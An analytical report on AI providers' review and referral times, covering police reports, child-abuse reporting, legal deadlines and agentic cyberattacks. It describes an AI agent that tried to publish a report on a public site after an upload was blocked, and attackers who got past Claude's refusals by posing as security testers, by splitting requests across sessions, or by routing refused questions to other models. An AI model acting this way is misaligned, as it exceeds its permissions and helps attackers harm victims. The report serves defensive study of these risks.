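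Legal liability could raise or lower the threshold for warning someone. If a court finds that reading a worrying conversation creates a duty to warn, providers may report almost everything their reviewers find disturbing, or they may review fewer conversations. 정 observes that a company that looks for danger could end up with more responsibility than one that never looked. In Korea, a provider that stays silent risks a negligence claim, and one that reports without an urgent danger to life or health risks a privacy claim. 정 recommends that companies set in advance who decides and on what criteria, and keep a tamper-proof record of each decision. Such a record would leave the parties in the Tumbler Ridge suits with much less to dispute about who turned down the referral and why.

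## After a report leaves the provider

The provider's turnaround time ends when it refers a case. The case may then pass through two or three agencies, each with its own backlog, before it reaches an officer who can visit the user. OpenAI has not published how long this takes. According to Rijo, it linked to news reports of two cases when it announced in October that its referrals were disrupting violent plots. Press coverage gives enough dates to trace part of each case's timeline. OpenAI picked these cases as successes from a much larger number, so the police probably acted faster on them than on most.

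### A threat in Florida

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Palm Beach County, began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about a girlfriend who had just left him. Over about two months, his messages turned into plans to kidnap her, kill her and then kill himself. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted the county sheriff.

Published accounts disagree about the dates. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) places the threats in March, while CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* reports that Zhou was in custody from May until his conviction in August. The most reliable account is *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026), a local report based on court records. It dates the FBI's notice to May and the guilty plea to 13 August.

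IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that the conversations started in March, which probably explains the earlier date. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) gives the exact day of the arrest and adds that Zhou left jail on bail two days later. Its dates fit Colton's statement that the plea came less than three months after the arrest.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Zhou starts writing to ChatGPT about the break-up |
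| Not public | OpenAI flags and reviews the messages, then alerts the FBI |
| About 23 May | The FBI passes two months of messages to the sheriff's office |
| 29 May | Deputies arrest Zhou |
| June | Prosecutors file charges |
| 13 August | Zhou pleads guilty and receives eight years' probation |

Only the last stage before the arrest has a known length, about six days. Nobody outside OpenAI and the FBI can tell how much of the earlier weeks went to detection, review and the FBI's handling.

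The sheriff's office used at least some of the six days to check the report. Deputies made sure the woman was safe, and detectives compared the ChatGPT messages with her screenshots of threats she had received. OpenAI did not have these screenshots, which showed that Zhou was already harassing her. Detectives also had reason to be careful with what he had told ChatGPT. He said he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns.

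Zhou wrote in one message that he would kill her by the end of the month. If he wrote it in May, the arrest came two days before his deadline. If he wrote it in March or April, the deadline had passed before the sheriff's office heard of him.

### A threat in Brazil

The Brazilian man who spent 54 days in custody was a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, whose cybercrime unit told the state police. Police said he had spent about two months discussing with ChatGPT what looked like a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, attack others and take his own life (Diniz, 2026, *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*).

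InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries a BBC report, dates the arrest to 19 June, three days after the ministry contacted the state police. The head of the state's cybercrime police said they prioritized the case because it was serious and the father seemed to be planning to kill his son by 20 June. As in Florida, the dates when OpenAI flagged the messages and told the FBI are not public.

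The investigation after the arrest was much slower. The man left custody on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release to delay in the investigation. In September prosecutors had still not charged him, and police were examining his phone and waiting for laboratory results, which do not seem to have had the same priority as the arrest.

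The cybercrime chief said officers had confirmed everything the platform reported, which is a strong claim given that they found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances. The noose supports the part of the report about suicide, but whether the bottles support the part about murder depends on what was in them. The man's lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. In one message, the man claimed to have offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son. If that person exists, police can question them, which could settle more than identifying the substances.

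Each extra agency also adds a chance of delay. If each of three agencies opens an urgent report within a day 90% of the time, and their delays are independent, all three do so only 73% of the time. The direct police contacts that OpenAI has promised Canada would remove at least one of these steps.

### What happens to reports of child abuse

Two cases are too few to show how police handle hundreds of referrals. Child sexual abuse reports are a better guide, because American companies have sent them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) for more than two decades. Between January and June 2026, NCMEC received 126,597 reports from OpenAI and 15,079 from Anthropic, or about 780 a day combined.

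OpenAI's reports covered 126,226 pieces of content, slightly less than one per report, so a typical report probably concerns a single image or none. Wired reported that OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's latest total is about 69% higher than a year earlier. Anthropic's three published categories add up to 14,825, and Anthropic does not explain the other 254.

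AI companies still account for a small share of the reports NCMEC receives. In 2023, NCMEC received 36.2 million reports and escalated about 64,000 of them as urgent, roughly one in 570. It estimates each suspect's location and sends the report to police there. In the United States, the report usually goes to one of 61 regional task forces, which then decides which reports to investigate.

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, interviewed 66 people about this process, including police officers and staff at platforms and NCMEC. Officers had too many reports, but their bigger difficulty was telling them apart. Two reports might each describe a man who uploaded one illegal image, with nothing to show which would lead to a child he was abusing at home and which would lead nowhere.

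Some police forces rank suspects using their own information. British police use a questionnaire called KIRAT, which asks about things like previous offences and access to children. Long, Alison and colleagues (2016) tested it on past offenders, and it put nearly all of those who had abused a child in person into its two highest risk levels. Much of the information for it is in police and social services records, which an AI provider can't see. A provider can therefore often help most by reliably identifying the suspect, so that an officer can look up the rest.

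### Thin reports and too many reports

Suppose a police unit receives 100 reports a month and can investigate 20 of them. Five of the 100 involve a child who is still being abused. If the reports give the unit no basis for choosing, it will reach one of those five on average. If they contain enough information for the unit to rank those five among the top 20, it will reach all of them.

Suppose a provider lowers its threshold and sends another 100 reports, all of them thin, one of which is real. Reading them takes 25 hours a month at 15 minutes each. Even if this took no time away from the unit's other work, a unit that still chose at random would reach 0.6 children a month instead of one, although the provider had reported more abuse.

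Figures from Ireland suggest that most reports reaching police are not actionable. Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, according to data the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained from them. They confirmed that 852 contained abuse material and considered 409 actionable, or about one in ten of all referrals. Another 471 were innocent, but police kept data on the people involved even after clearing them. These figures are old, and few if any of the reports came from AI companies.

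American law does little to discourage reports with little detail. A large provider faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report, but the law lets the provider decide what a report contains. The safest course for the company is therefore to report everything with minimal detail. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports about images found in AI training data. Amazon did not say where the images came from, and NCMEC said police could do nothing with them.

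Whether police need a warrant to open a reported image can also depend on whether someone at the company has looked at it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court considered four images that Google had reported because their hashes matched known material. No Google employee had opened them, and the court ruled that the police officer who opened them needed a warrant. Other American courts disagree, but where this rule applies, a brief review by the provider's staff can save the police from having to get a warrant.

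AI adds a complication that older reports did not have, because a picture may now show a real child, an altered photograph of a real child, or no real child. If the report doesn't state whether the user uploaded the image or had the model generate it, investigators may spend weeks looking for a victim who doesn't exist.

### What a usable report contains

Take the earlier invented case of a man in Brazil who tells a chatbot that he is going to his ex-wife's house to hurt her. The provider could report him in either of these ways:

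| | Thin report | Usable report |
|---|---|---|
| User | An email address | Name, phone number, and recent IP addresses with times and time zone |
| Place | Brazil | The city, and how the provider worked it out |
| Threat | "Violent content" | His exact words, with the model's replies before and after |
| Timing | Date of the report | He says he is leaving tonight and was last active at 21:40 local time |
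| Checks | None mentioned | A reviewer read the whole conversation and saw no sign of fiction |
| Unknown | Nothing mentioned | The ex-wife's address, and whether he has a weapon |
| Contact | A general inbox | A named person on duty tonight, who has preserved the account data |

The usable version of the report takes perhaps 20 minutes longer to write, but the provider should not wait until it is finished to tell anyone. It can telephone with the name, place and threat, and send the rest afterwards.

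The notice to the FBI about Zhou did several of these things well. According to the arrest affidavit quoted by CNN Chile, the notice listed his threats, described the plan and warned that he was tracking the woman's schedule. But the logs contained only Zhou's messages, not ChatGPT's replies, according to Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, which cites the Palm Beach Post. The farmer's lawyer in Brazil also complains that the replies were missing, so leaving them out may be OpenAI's usual practice. The replies can show whether a user was answering a question, continuing a story or ignoring repeated advice to get help.

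Sending the complete record without a guide causes a different delay. If a user wrote 3,000 messages in two months and an officer needs ten seconds for each, reading them takes more than eight hours. With a page of key passages, each linked to its place in the full log, the officer can judge the urgency first and check the context later.

### The legal clocks

Several laws now set deadlines for reports by AI companies. Most cover harm that has already happened and require companies to report to a regulator instead of the police.

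| Rule | Applies from | What starts the clock | Time limit | Does misuse by a user count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US child abuse reporting law | In force before chatbots | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | As soon as reasonably possible | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | February 2024 | Awareness of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | "Promptly" | Yes |
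| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | August 2025 | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Probably, if the model contributed to the harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice, December 2027 | Awareness of a serious incident with a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | Only if it involves a high-risk system |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only in a few extreme cases |
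| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Learning of a critical safety incident | 72 hours | Much as in California |

Article 18 comes closest to a general duty to warn. It covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as those that already have, and it requires only a suspicion, arguably a lower threshold than OpenAI's own test of an imminent and credible risk. The company must notify the authorities of the EU country concerned or, if it can't identify that country, Europol or the authorities in its home country. But the duty applies only to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. A saved chat history seems to fit that description, though a provider could argue that a private conversation with a model is a different kind of service.

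The AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not ordinary chatbots. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models and requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious damage to health, property or the environment. The first report can be short, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

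SB 53's reporting deadline rarely applies to what users do. It covers critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also involve certain conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. Other critical safety incidents involve stolen models and models that escape control or deceive their developer. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed or injured about 33 people, which is below the casualty threshold. New York modelled its definitions on California's, and its shorter deadline does not apply until 1 January.

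None of the incident-reporting rules would have produced a warning in June 2025, because no one had yet come to harm. American federal law wouldn't have required one either. APPSO notes that the Stored Communications Act allows a company to disclose messages in a life-threatening emergency but does not require it to.

Canada already required internet services to notify the police of child sexual abuse material as soon as feasible. For threats of violence, the clearest change since Tumbler Ridge is that OpenAI has voluntarily loosened its criteria and promised direct contacts with the police. It has not published a time limit for either.

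Nearly all these time limits start when the company knows or becomes aware of something, which leaves open when awareness begins. If it begins when a reviewer reads the case, a threat can sit in the queue for nine hours before the time limit starts, and slow review brings a company no closer to breaking the law. If it begins when the classifier flags the case, a provider with 100,000 false alarms a day would be "aware" of 100,000 suspicions that no person has checked. A sensible rule might start the time limit when a case enters the urgent queue, since by then software has identified a specific reason to think that someone is in danger.

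### How deadlines distort triage

Deadlines lead reviewers to work on whatever is due soonest, even when another case is more harmful. Suppose a reviewer becomes free at 16:00. An incident report about harm that ended two weeks ago is due at 18:00 and needs two hours of work. The threat from the earlier example has just arrived, with an expected harm of 100 points an hour, and takes 20 minutes to review. Finishing the report first adds 200 points of expected harm, while reviewing the threat first makes the report 20 minutes late.

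The company should obviously handle the threat first, but it may be fined if the report is late, whereas leaving the threat for two hours breaks no fixed limit. Work due at a set time, such as 18:00, tends to get done before work that is only due "promptly".

Deadlines can also encourage reviewers to neglect old cases, just as a median that leaves out open cases can. If managers count only the share of cases finished on time, finishing a case that is already late doesn't improve the figure.

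A national target required English emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours, and many patients left just before the limit. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) found that the target also led doctors to admit more people and order more tests, but that it cut waits for the affected patients by about 20 minutes and lowered their death rate by about 14%. A deadline can therefore be worth having even if it distorts how staff work, at least when people are in danger while they wait. A deadline for paperwork about past harm has no such benefit to offset the distortion.

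A provider can avoid much of the conflict by giving regulatory reports to different staff and starting them on the first day instead of the fourteenth. For threats to life, it can set its own time limit in minutes, measured from when the case is flagged, and record how many cases are overdue and how late each one is.

Short deadlines can also shift the work of checking reports to the police. A reviewer who is still unsure with an hour left will be tempted to send the report, because a mistaken referral does the company little harm, while a late one may do it a great deal. The sheriff's office or task force then has to check the report with less information about the conversation than the provider had.

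## How fast agents act, and what a late review can still achieve

In most of the earlier examples, a person had to type each message, which limited how much harm they could do before a reviewer opened the case. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a series of actions, with little or no human input between them. It can break into a company's network and copy the customer database in less time than the courier fraud case waited in its first queue.

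Most of the published figures come from two Anthropic reports. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| What is timed | Published example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' requests | The 2025 campaign at its busiest | Several per second |
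| One stage of an attack | Copying and sorting a database in the 2025 campaign | 2 to 6 hours |
| A whole breach | The fastest cases from 2026 | 2 to 3 hours |
| Review of an account or post | Facebook's median for users' notices; its average for prominent users | 9.2 hours; more than 5 days |
| Investigation | Anthropic's response to the 2025 campaign | 10 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how long a case waits after their own software flags it, so the table uses Facebook's figures for review. The request rate is for many agents working at once, since a single agent probably needs at least a few seconds to write a command and read the result. At three requests per second, 5,000 requests take less than half an hour, but a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 14 hours to read them.

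Security companies measure intruders' speed from the victim's side, using *breakout time*, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first computer they enter to another on the same network. One of them, CrowdStrike, put the average for criminal intrusions at 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025. Even a provider that reviewed every case within an hour would be too late to confine the average intruder to one computer.

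Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency says AI has made attackers faster and more persistent and lets them work at a larger scale for less money. Attackers exploit old weaknesses, but an agent can find a forgotten access key in minutes. An agent's persistence can also help a slow reviewer, because repeated attempts after failures give the provider more time to notice it.

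In the most automated cases from 2026, Anthropic also saw groups of agents attack several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision. METR measures a related ability, the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. The model may finish them much sooner. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and a doubling time of about 129 days, which would mean a sevenfold increase in a year. These figures don't include newer frontier models.

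### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected the Chinese group's campaign in mid-September 2025. It has not said when the campaign began, so how long detection took is unknown. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

Human operators chose each target and told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude then searched the target's network for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. After an operator approved the break-in, Claude collected passwords and tried them on other systems. It also copied data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service.

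Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of this work. Two of its examples compare the model's time with the operator's:

| Stage | Claude | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

Together the two stages take three to ten hours, not counting the theft of passwords between them. Anthropic's investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, so it probably closed some early, but ten days is long enough for the group to complete both stages at least 24 times with an undiscovered account. Most attempts failed, and Claude sometimes slowed the group down by reporting passwords that did not work, but a provider can't rely on newer models to make the same mistakes.

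By the time the bans took effect, the group had stolen data. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams, who would use it for longer operations. In the database example, Claude had created a hidden user account on the victim's system. Closing the group's Claude accounts would not close the hidden one, so the victim had to find and remove it.

### How much a ban can still prevent

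The 2026 report gives enough durations to estimate what a faster ban would have achieved. Several cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. One attack went from a single stolen developer token (a digital key) to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, agents collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, roughly one set a minute.

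Other operations lasted longer. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days by repeating one successful method with small changes. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's stolen Claude access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, also with stolen keys.

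If harm is spread evenly over an operation and a ban ends it, the share of harm that the ban prevents is

1 − L / T

where L is latency, measured from the start of the operation, and T is how long the operation would otherwise last. If latency exceeds T, the ban prevents nothing.

| Operation | Length | Ban after 1 hour | Ban after 1 day | Ban after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over one company's cloud | 3 hours | 67% | 0% | 0% |
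| Collecting login tokens | 34 hours | 97% | 29% | 0% |
| Attacking 30 AI companies | 4 days | 99% | 75% | 0% |
| Using one stolen key | 3 weeks | almost 100% | 95% | 52% |
| Hacktivist campaign | 1 month | almost 100% | 97% | 67% |

A day's delay makes a ban useless against the three-hour attack but reduces the share of the month-long attack it can prevent by only a few percentage points. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. If the break-ins happened at a steady pace, a ban after ten days would have spared about nine of those 14.

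Harm is rarely spread this evenly over time. In a single breach, most of it comes when the intruder copies the data near the end, so a ban after an hour might prevent nearly all of it. Some of the longer operations may also have ended only because Anthropic stopped them, in which case an early ban would prevent more harm than the table shows.

Slow review does the least damage when the harm hasn't started. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. Anthropic's report covers only operations the company disrupted from December onwards, so the agency apparently kept its account for at least 11 more weeks. The articles had attracted few real readers by then, so the delay probably did little harm.

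The same delay can do serious harm in other cases. The operators of a network of more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play thousands of invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The users believed they were talking to real people and paid to continue. At that rate, each extra day of review allowed about 170,000 more messages.

### Why the evidence arrives late

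No single exchange on the dating apps revealed the fraud, because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app and the payments happened elsewhere. Single exchanges also didn't expose a Russian buyer who used Claude to evade European trade controls on goods for defence customers, because each request for a price quote or supplier list looked ordinary.

Attackers may also divide their work deliberately. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but it refused less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions.

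A simple model shows the effect on timing. Suppose one in 10,000 accounts that use network tools is attacking someone, and an attacker is three times as likely as an honest user to take each suspicious step, such as a scan or a login attempt. The attacker's agent takes one such step every 15 minutes and finishes copying the data after three hours. The odds of an attack after n steps are about 3ⁿ to 10,000.

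| Time | Suspicious steps | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 0.8% |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 6 | 7% |
| 2 hours | 8 | 40% |
| 2 hours 30 minutes | 10 | 86% |
| 3 hours | 12 | 98% |

A provider that waits until it is 98% sure that a user is an attacker will act after the data has gone. If it acts at 7%, it has an hour and a half to spare, but it will stop about 14 honest users for every attacker. That is too many for a ban, though perhaps not for a short automatic pause. If the attacker spreads the 12 steps over four accounts, each account shows only three steps, and the probability for each account stays below 0.3%.

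The model is also too optimistic, because the steps, like repeated flags on one account, are not independent evidence. A professional security tester takes nearly all the same steps, so a reviewer needs a fact from outside the conversation, such as whether the target agreed to a test. The target may take a day to answer, much longer than the attack lasts.

### What investigators can do with more time

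An investigator who has days can connect those four accounts. Anthropic linked 16 accounts to two Iranian surveillance units that used the same central database, although the units worked differently. It also traced a large operation to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which was secretly collecting Claude's answers to train its own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Closing accounts one at a time would have achieved little, so identifying the organisation behind them was worth the extra time.

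Companies can find repeat offenders by sharing what they learn. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse. The tip led Anthropic to an account that was producing Kenyan political tweets in batches of 50 and presenting them as the views of ordinary citizens.

Late review can still help victims who don't know about the attack. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic notified affected organisations during its ten-day investigation. A company that gets a warning can cancel stolen passwords and look for hidden accounts. Suppose the thief with 2,100 sets of login tokens uses 100 a day. A warning after ten days comes too late for 1,000 but can still protect the other 1,100. If the attacker billed the attack to a stolen key, the key's owner needs a warning too, or the attacker may keep using it.

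Investigations also give the provider confirmed examples of misuse for training its classifiers. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and started building tools to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Such changes come too late for the first victims but can reduce the time it takes to detect later attacks.

Some findings go out of date quickly. A Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. A digital fingerprint taken ten days earlier may therefore no longer match the malware. Patterns in how a group works, such as the order of its requests or the way it opens accounts, are harder to change and probably more useful to share.

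### Harm that a ban can't undo

Victims can't replace some kinds of stolen data, such as a medical history, the way they can replace a password. The French-speaking hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. They combined stolen material with tens of millions of records from other breaches and published a search engine where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name. Banning the hacktivist from Claude did not take the data back from people who had already copied it. Stolen money can sometimes be recovered if the bank hears about the fraud within hours, but rarely after the criminals have moved it through several accounts or into cryptocurrency.

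Software that someone built with a model's help also keeps working after a ban. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs on local computers with a different AI model. The ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to develop the system further, but the intelligence service could keep using the system.

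Banned users may also come back. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a service that gave hidden access to Claude to virologists in countries Anthropic does not serve. Some of them were working on a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic's classifier had blocked the requests, and the company later banned the accounts and helped take down the networks behind them. The operator was back within days. The developer then changed the service so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

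A ban can therefore move misuse to a place where the provider can't see it. The NCSC says attackers often run their agents on cheap, downloadable open models or buy access through illegal resellers. Nobody reviews what a person does with a model on their own computer. The NCSC also says today's attacking agents are easy for their victims to detect, so the victim may have a better chance than the AI provider of stopping an attack in time.

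### When the records are gone

Investigators can link accounts and identify victims only if the provider still has the conversations. Anthropic once searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions. It found about 35 biological research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with possible military uses. Without stored conversations, it could have examined only new activity.

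Retention periods differ widely. Under its standard terms for developers in 2025, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic's terms that year allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its classifiers had flagged them as violations. For business customers with zero data retention, the provider stores no conversations.

Suppose an attacker uses a model for 30 days, and a victim discovers the attack two weeks after it ends. If the provider keeps logs for 30 days, it can still see the last 16 days of the campaign. If its investigators take another ten days to open the case and nobody has saved the logs, only six days are left. The earliest victims, whose data the attacker has had longest, are then the hardest to identify. The provider can avoid losing those ten days of logs by saving the relevant records as soon as a credible report arrives, before investigating.

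With zero retention, the provider may have little more than billing records and request counts. The service for virologists used zero retention to hide its users' conversations, and some of those users kept reaching Claude through companies with zero retention even after the bans. Software can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but nobody can go back and review an earlier request when a later discovery makes it look suspicious. When the customer keeps the records, as in the system that replaced Anthropic's 30-day rule, investigators depend on the customer to search and share them.

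Longer retention increases the privacy risk to people who have done nothing wrong. Nearly all the stored conversations are theirs, and a thief or a government could obtain them. Keeping only flagged conversations for longer reduces that risk. But if the classifier misses an attack and a victim reports it later, the provider will already have deleted the conversations it needs, along with the other unflagged ones.

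## Pausing agents first and reviewing afterwards

An agent can finish an attack before a reviewer opens the case, but software can stop the agent within seconds. A provider can therefore take a provisional action immediately and have a reviewer later lift it or make it permanent, as OpenAI did with suspected child abuse images in 2024. Agents are harder to stop safely because an innocent user's agent may be halfway through a job.

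### From slowing down to suspending the account

| Step | What it stops | What it costs an innocent user |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Nothing outright, but reviewers get more time | Long jobs finish late |
| Block one action | A single upload, deletion or login | The agent has to find another way or ask |
| Pause the session | Everything the agent would do next | The job stops, perhaps at a bad moment |
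| Revoke credentials | Every program that uses the same key | Someone has to install a new key everywhere |
| Suspend the account | All the user's sessions and keys | All work with that provider stops |

A rate limit affects agents much more than people. If the limit is one request every ten seconds, someone who reads each answer will hardly notice, but an agent that could have made 5,000 requests in half an hour will need about 14 hours.

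Blocking one action lets the rest of the job continue. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Software blocked the publication and prompted the user for instructions. However, an attacker learns which action caused the block, and their agent can try another route.

Pausing the session prevents that, but it doesn't stop programs the agent has already started. If the agent has launched a script that copies a victim's database, the script will finish without further input from the model.

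Revoking a key makes most sense when a thief is using it, as when ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's Claude key. Revoking that key would have stopped the thieves and let the victim create a new key, while suspending the account would have cut off the victim too. A provider can also withdraw an agent's access to email or files that the user connected through the provider's service, but it can't cancel passwords the agent has stolen from someone else.

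Suspending the account is the right step when the user is the suspect, because a user can start a new session if only the current one is stopped. A wrongful suspension is also the most disruptive mistake, because it can cut off hundreds of employees who share one company account.

### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it does to innocent users. On average, this is true if

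p × H × (1 − e^(−λw)) > (1 − p) × c × w

Here p is the probability of misuse, H is the harm it would do, and w is the wait for review. The rate at which the harm occurs is λ, which is not the arrival rate of cases here, so 1 − e^(−λw) is the chance that the harm occurs before the reviewer gets to the case. On the right, c is the loss to the user from each minute of a wrongful pause.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that an agent is about to do $100,000 of damage. λ is 0.1 per minute, so the damage would occur after ten minutes on average. A wrongful pause costs $5 per minute.

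| Wait for review | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost of a wrongful pause | Lowest p that justifies a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $787 | $25 | 0.06% |
| 30 minutes | $1,900 | $147 | 0.16% |
| 8 hours | $2,000 | $2,352 | 2.3% |
| 3 days | $2,000 | about $21,000 | 18% |

Pausing first is clearly right when the wait for review is 30 minutes. It starts to do more harm than it prevents at just under seven hours, and at three days it does ten times as much. The harm prevented gets close to its $2,000 maximum within an hour, while the cost to innocent users keeps growing for as long as they wait.

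Pausing is therefore easier to justify when review is fast. A provider that reviews cases in 30 minutes can justify pausing more than 600 innocent users for every attacker, but one that takes three days can justify fewer than five. Fast review also makes errors in the estimate of p less important. With a 30-minute review, pausing would still be right if the software had overestimated the risk twelvefold.

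A provider that can't review quickly can use a milder step, such as blocking only the suspicious kind of action. If this costs an innocent user 25 cents a minute, instead of $5 for a full pause, three days of it costs about $1,060 on average, which is worthwhile as long as the block stops the attack. Automatically lifting a full pause after a few hours is a poor compromise, because innocent users have already lost money and the attacker can resume.

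Slow misuse may not need a pause. If the damage typically took 1,000 minutes instead of ten, a 2% risk would not justify a pause, however long the wait for a reviewer. A reviewer who opened the case within 30 minutes would do so before the damage occurred 97% of the time.

The formula assumes that reviewers always decide correctly. If they wrongly released one attacker in five, the benefit of a pause with a 30-minute wait would fall to about $1,520, still ten times the cost. Wrongly confirming a pause is a more serious mistake for the user, who may then have to wait weeks for an appeal. The formula also assigns the same cost to every minute of a pause, which isn't accurate for all work.

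### How many reviewers it takes

If a provider's agents run 10 million sessions a day and software pauses 0.1% of them, reviewers get 10,000 cases a day, about a sixth as many as the accounts Anthropic banned each day in early 2026. At six minutes per case, the reviews take 1,000 hours a day, which would require 125 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks.

About 417 cases would arrive every hour, day and night. If they arrive at random times, 42 reviewers on duty can just keep up, and a case waits about 17 minutes on average before someone opens it. With 43 reviewers the average wait falls to three or four minutes, and with 50 it falls to a few seconds. Keeping 50 people on duty at all times takes about 210 full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave.

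Real traffic is less even, because many people start their agents during working hours. If twice as many cases as usual arrived for four hours, a team of 50 would fall 1,333 cases behind, and a new case would then wait two hours and 40 minutes.

Hiring more reviewers can easily be worth the money. If a pause costs each user $5 a minute, shortening every pause by one minute would save the 9,800 innocent users about $49,000 a day. At $50 an hour, the team's 1,000 hours cost $50,000, so doubling the team would pay for itself if it shortened the average pause by little more than a minute. However, most of the savings would go to customers rather than to the provider, which pays the reviewers.

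Pausing also changes which case a reviewer should open first. A paused agent does no further harm, so a longer wait hurts only innocent users. Under the cμ rule, the holding cost of a paused case is (1 − p) × c, where p is the chance of misuse and c is the harm per minute of pausing an innocent user. A case with a 2% chance of misuse should therefore be reviewed before one with a 50% chance, if c is the same for both and the reviews take equally long. This is the opposite of the order for agents still running. Cases where a victim may need a warning are an exception, because a thief can still use stolen passwords during the pause.

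### Asking the user to approve each action

A provider could avoid employing reviewers by having the agent ask its user to approve each risky action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this by default until August 2026. The user is available immediately and usually knows better than an outside reviewer whether an action makes sense.

But users approve almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Many users also turn the questions off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

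A high approval rate could mean that most actions are harmless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. In each session, one approval request showed an obviously dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so attention seems to fade with repetition, as it does among reviewers.

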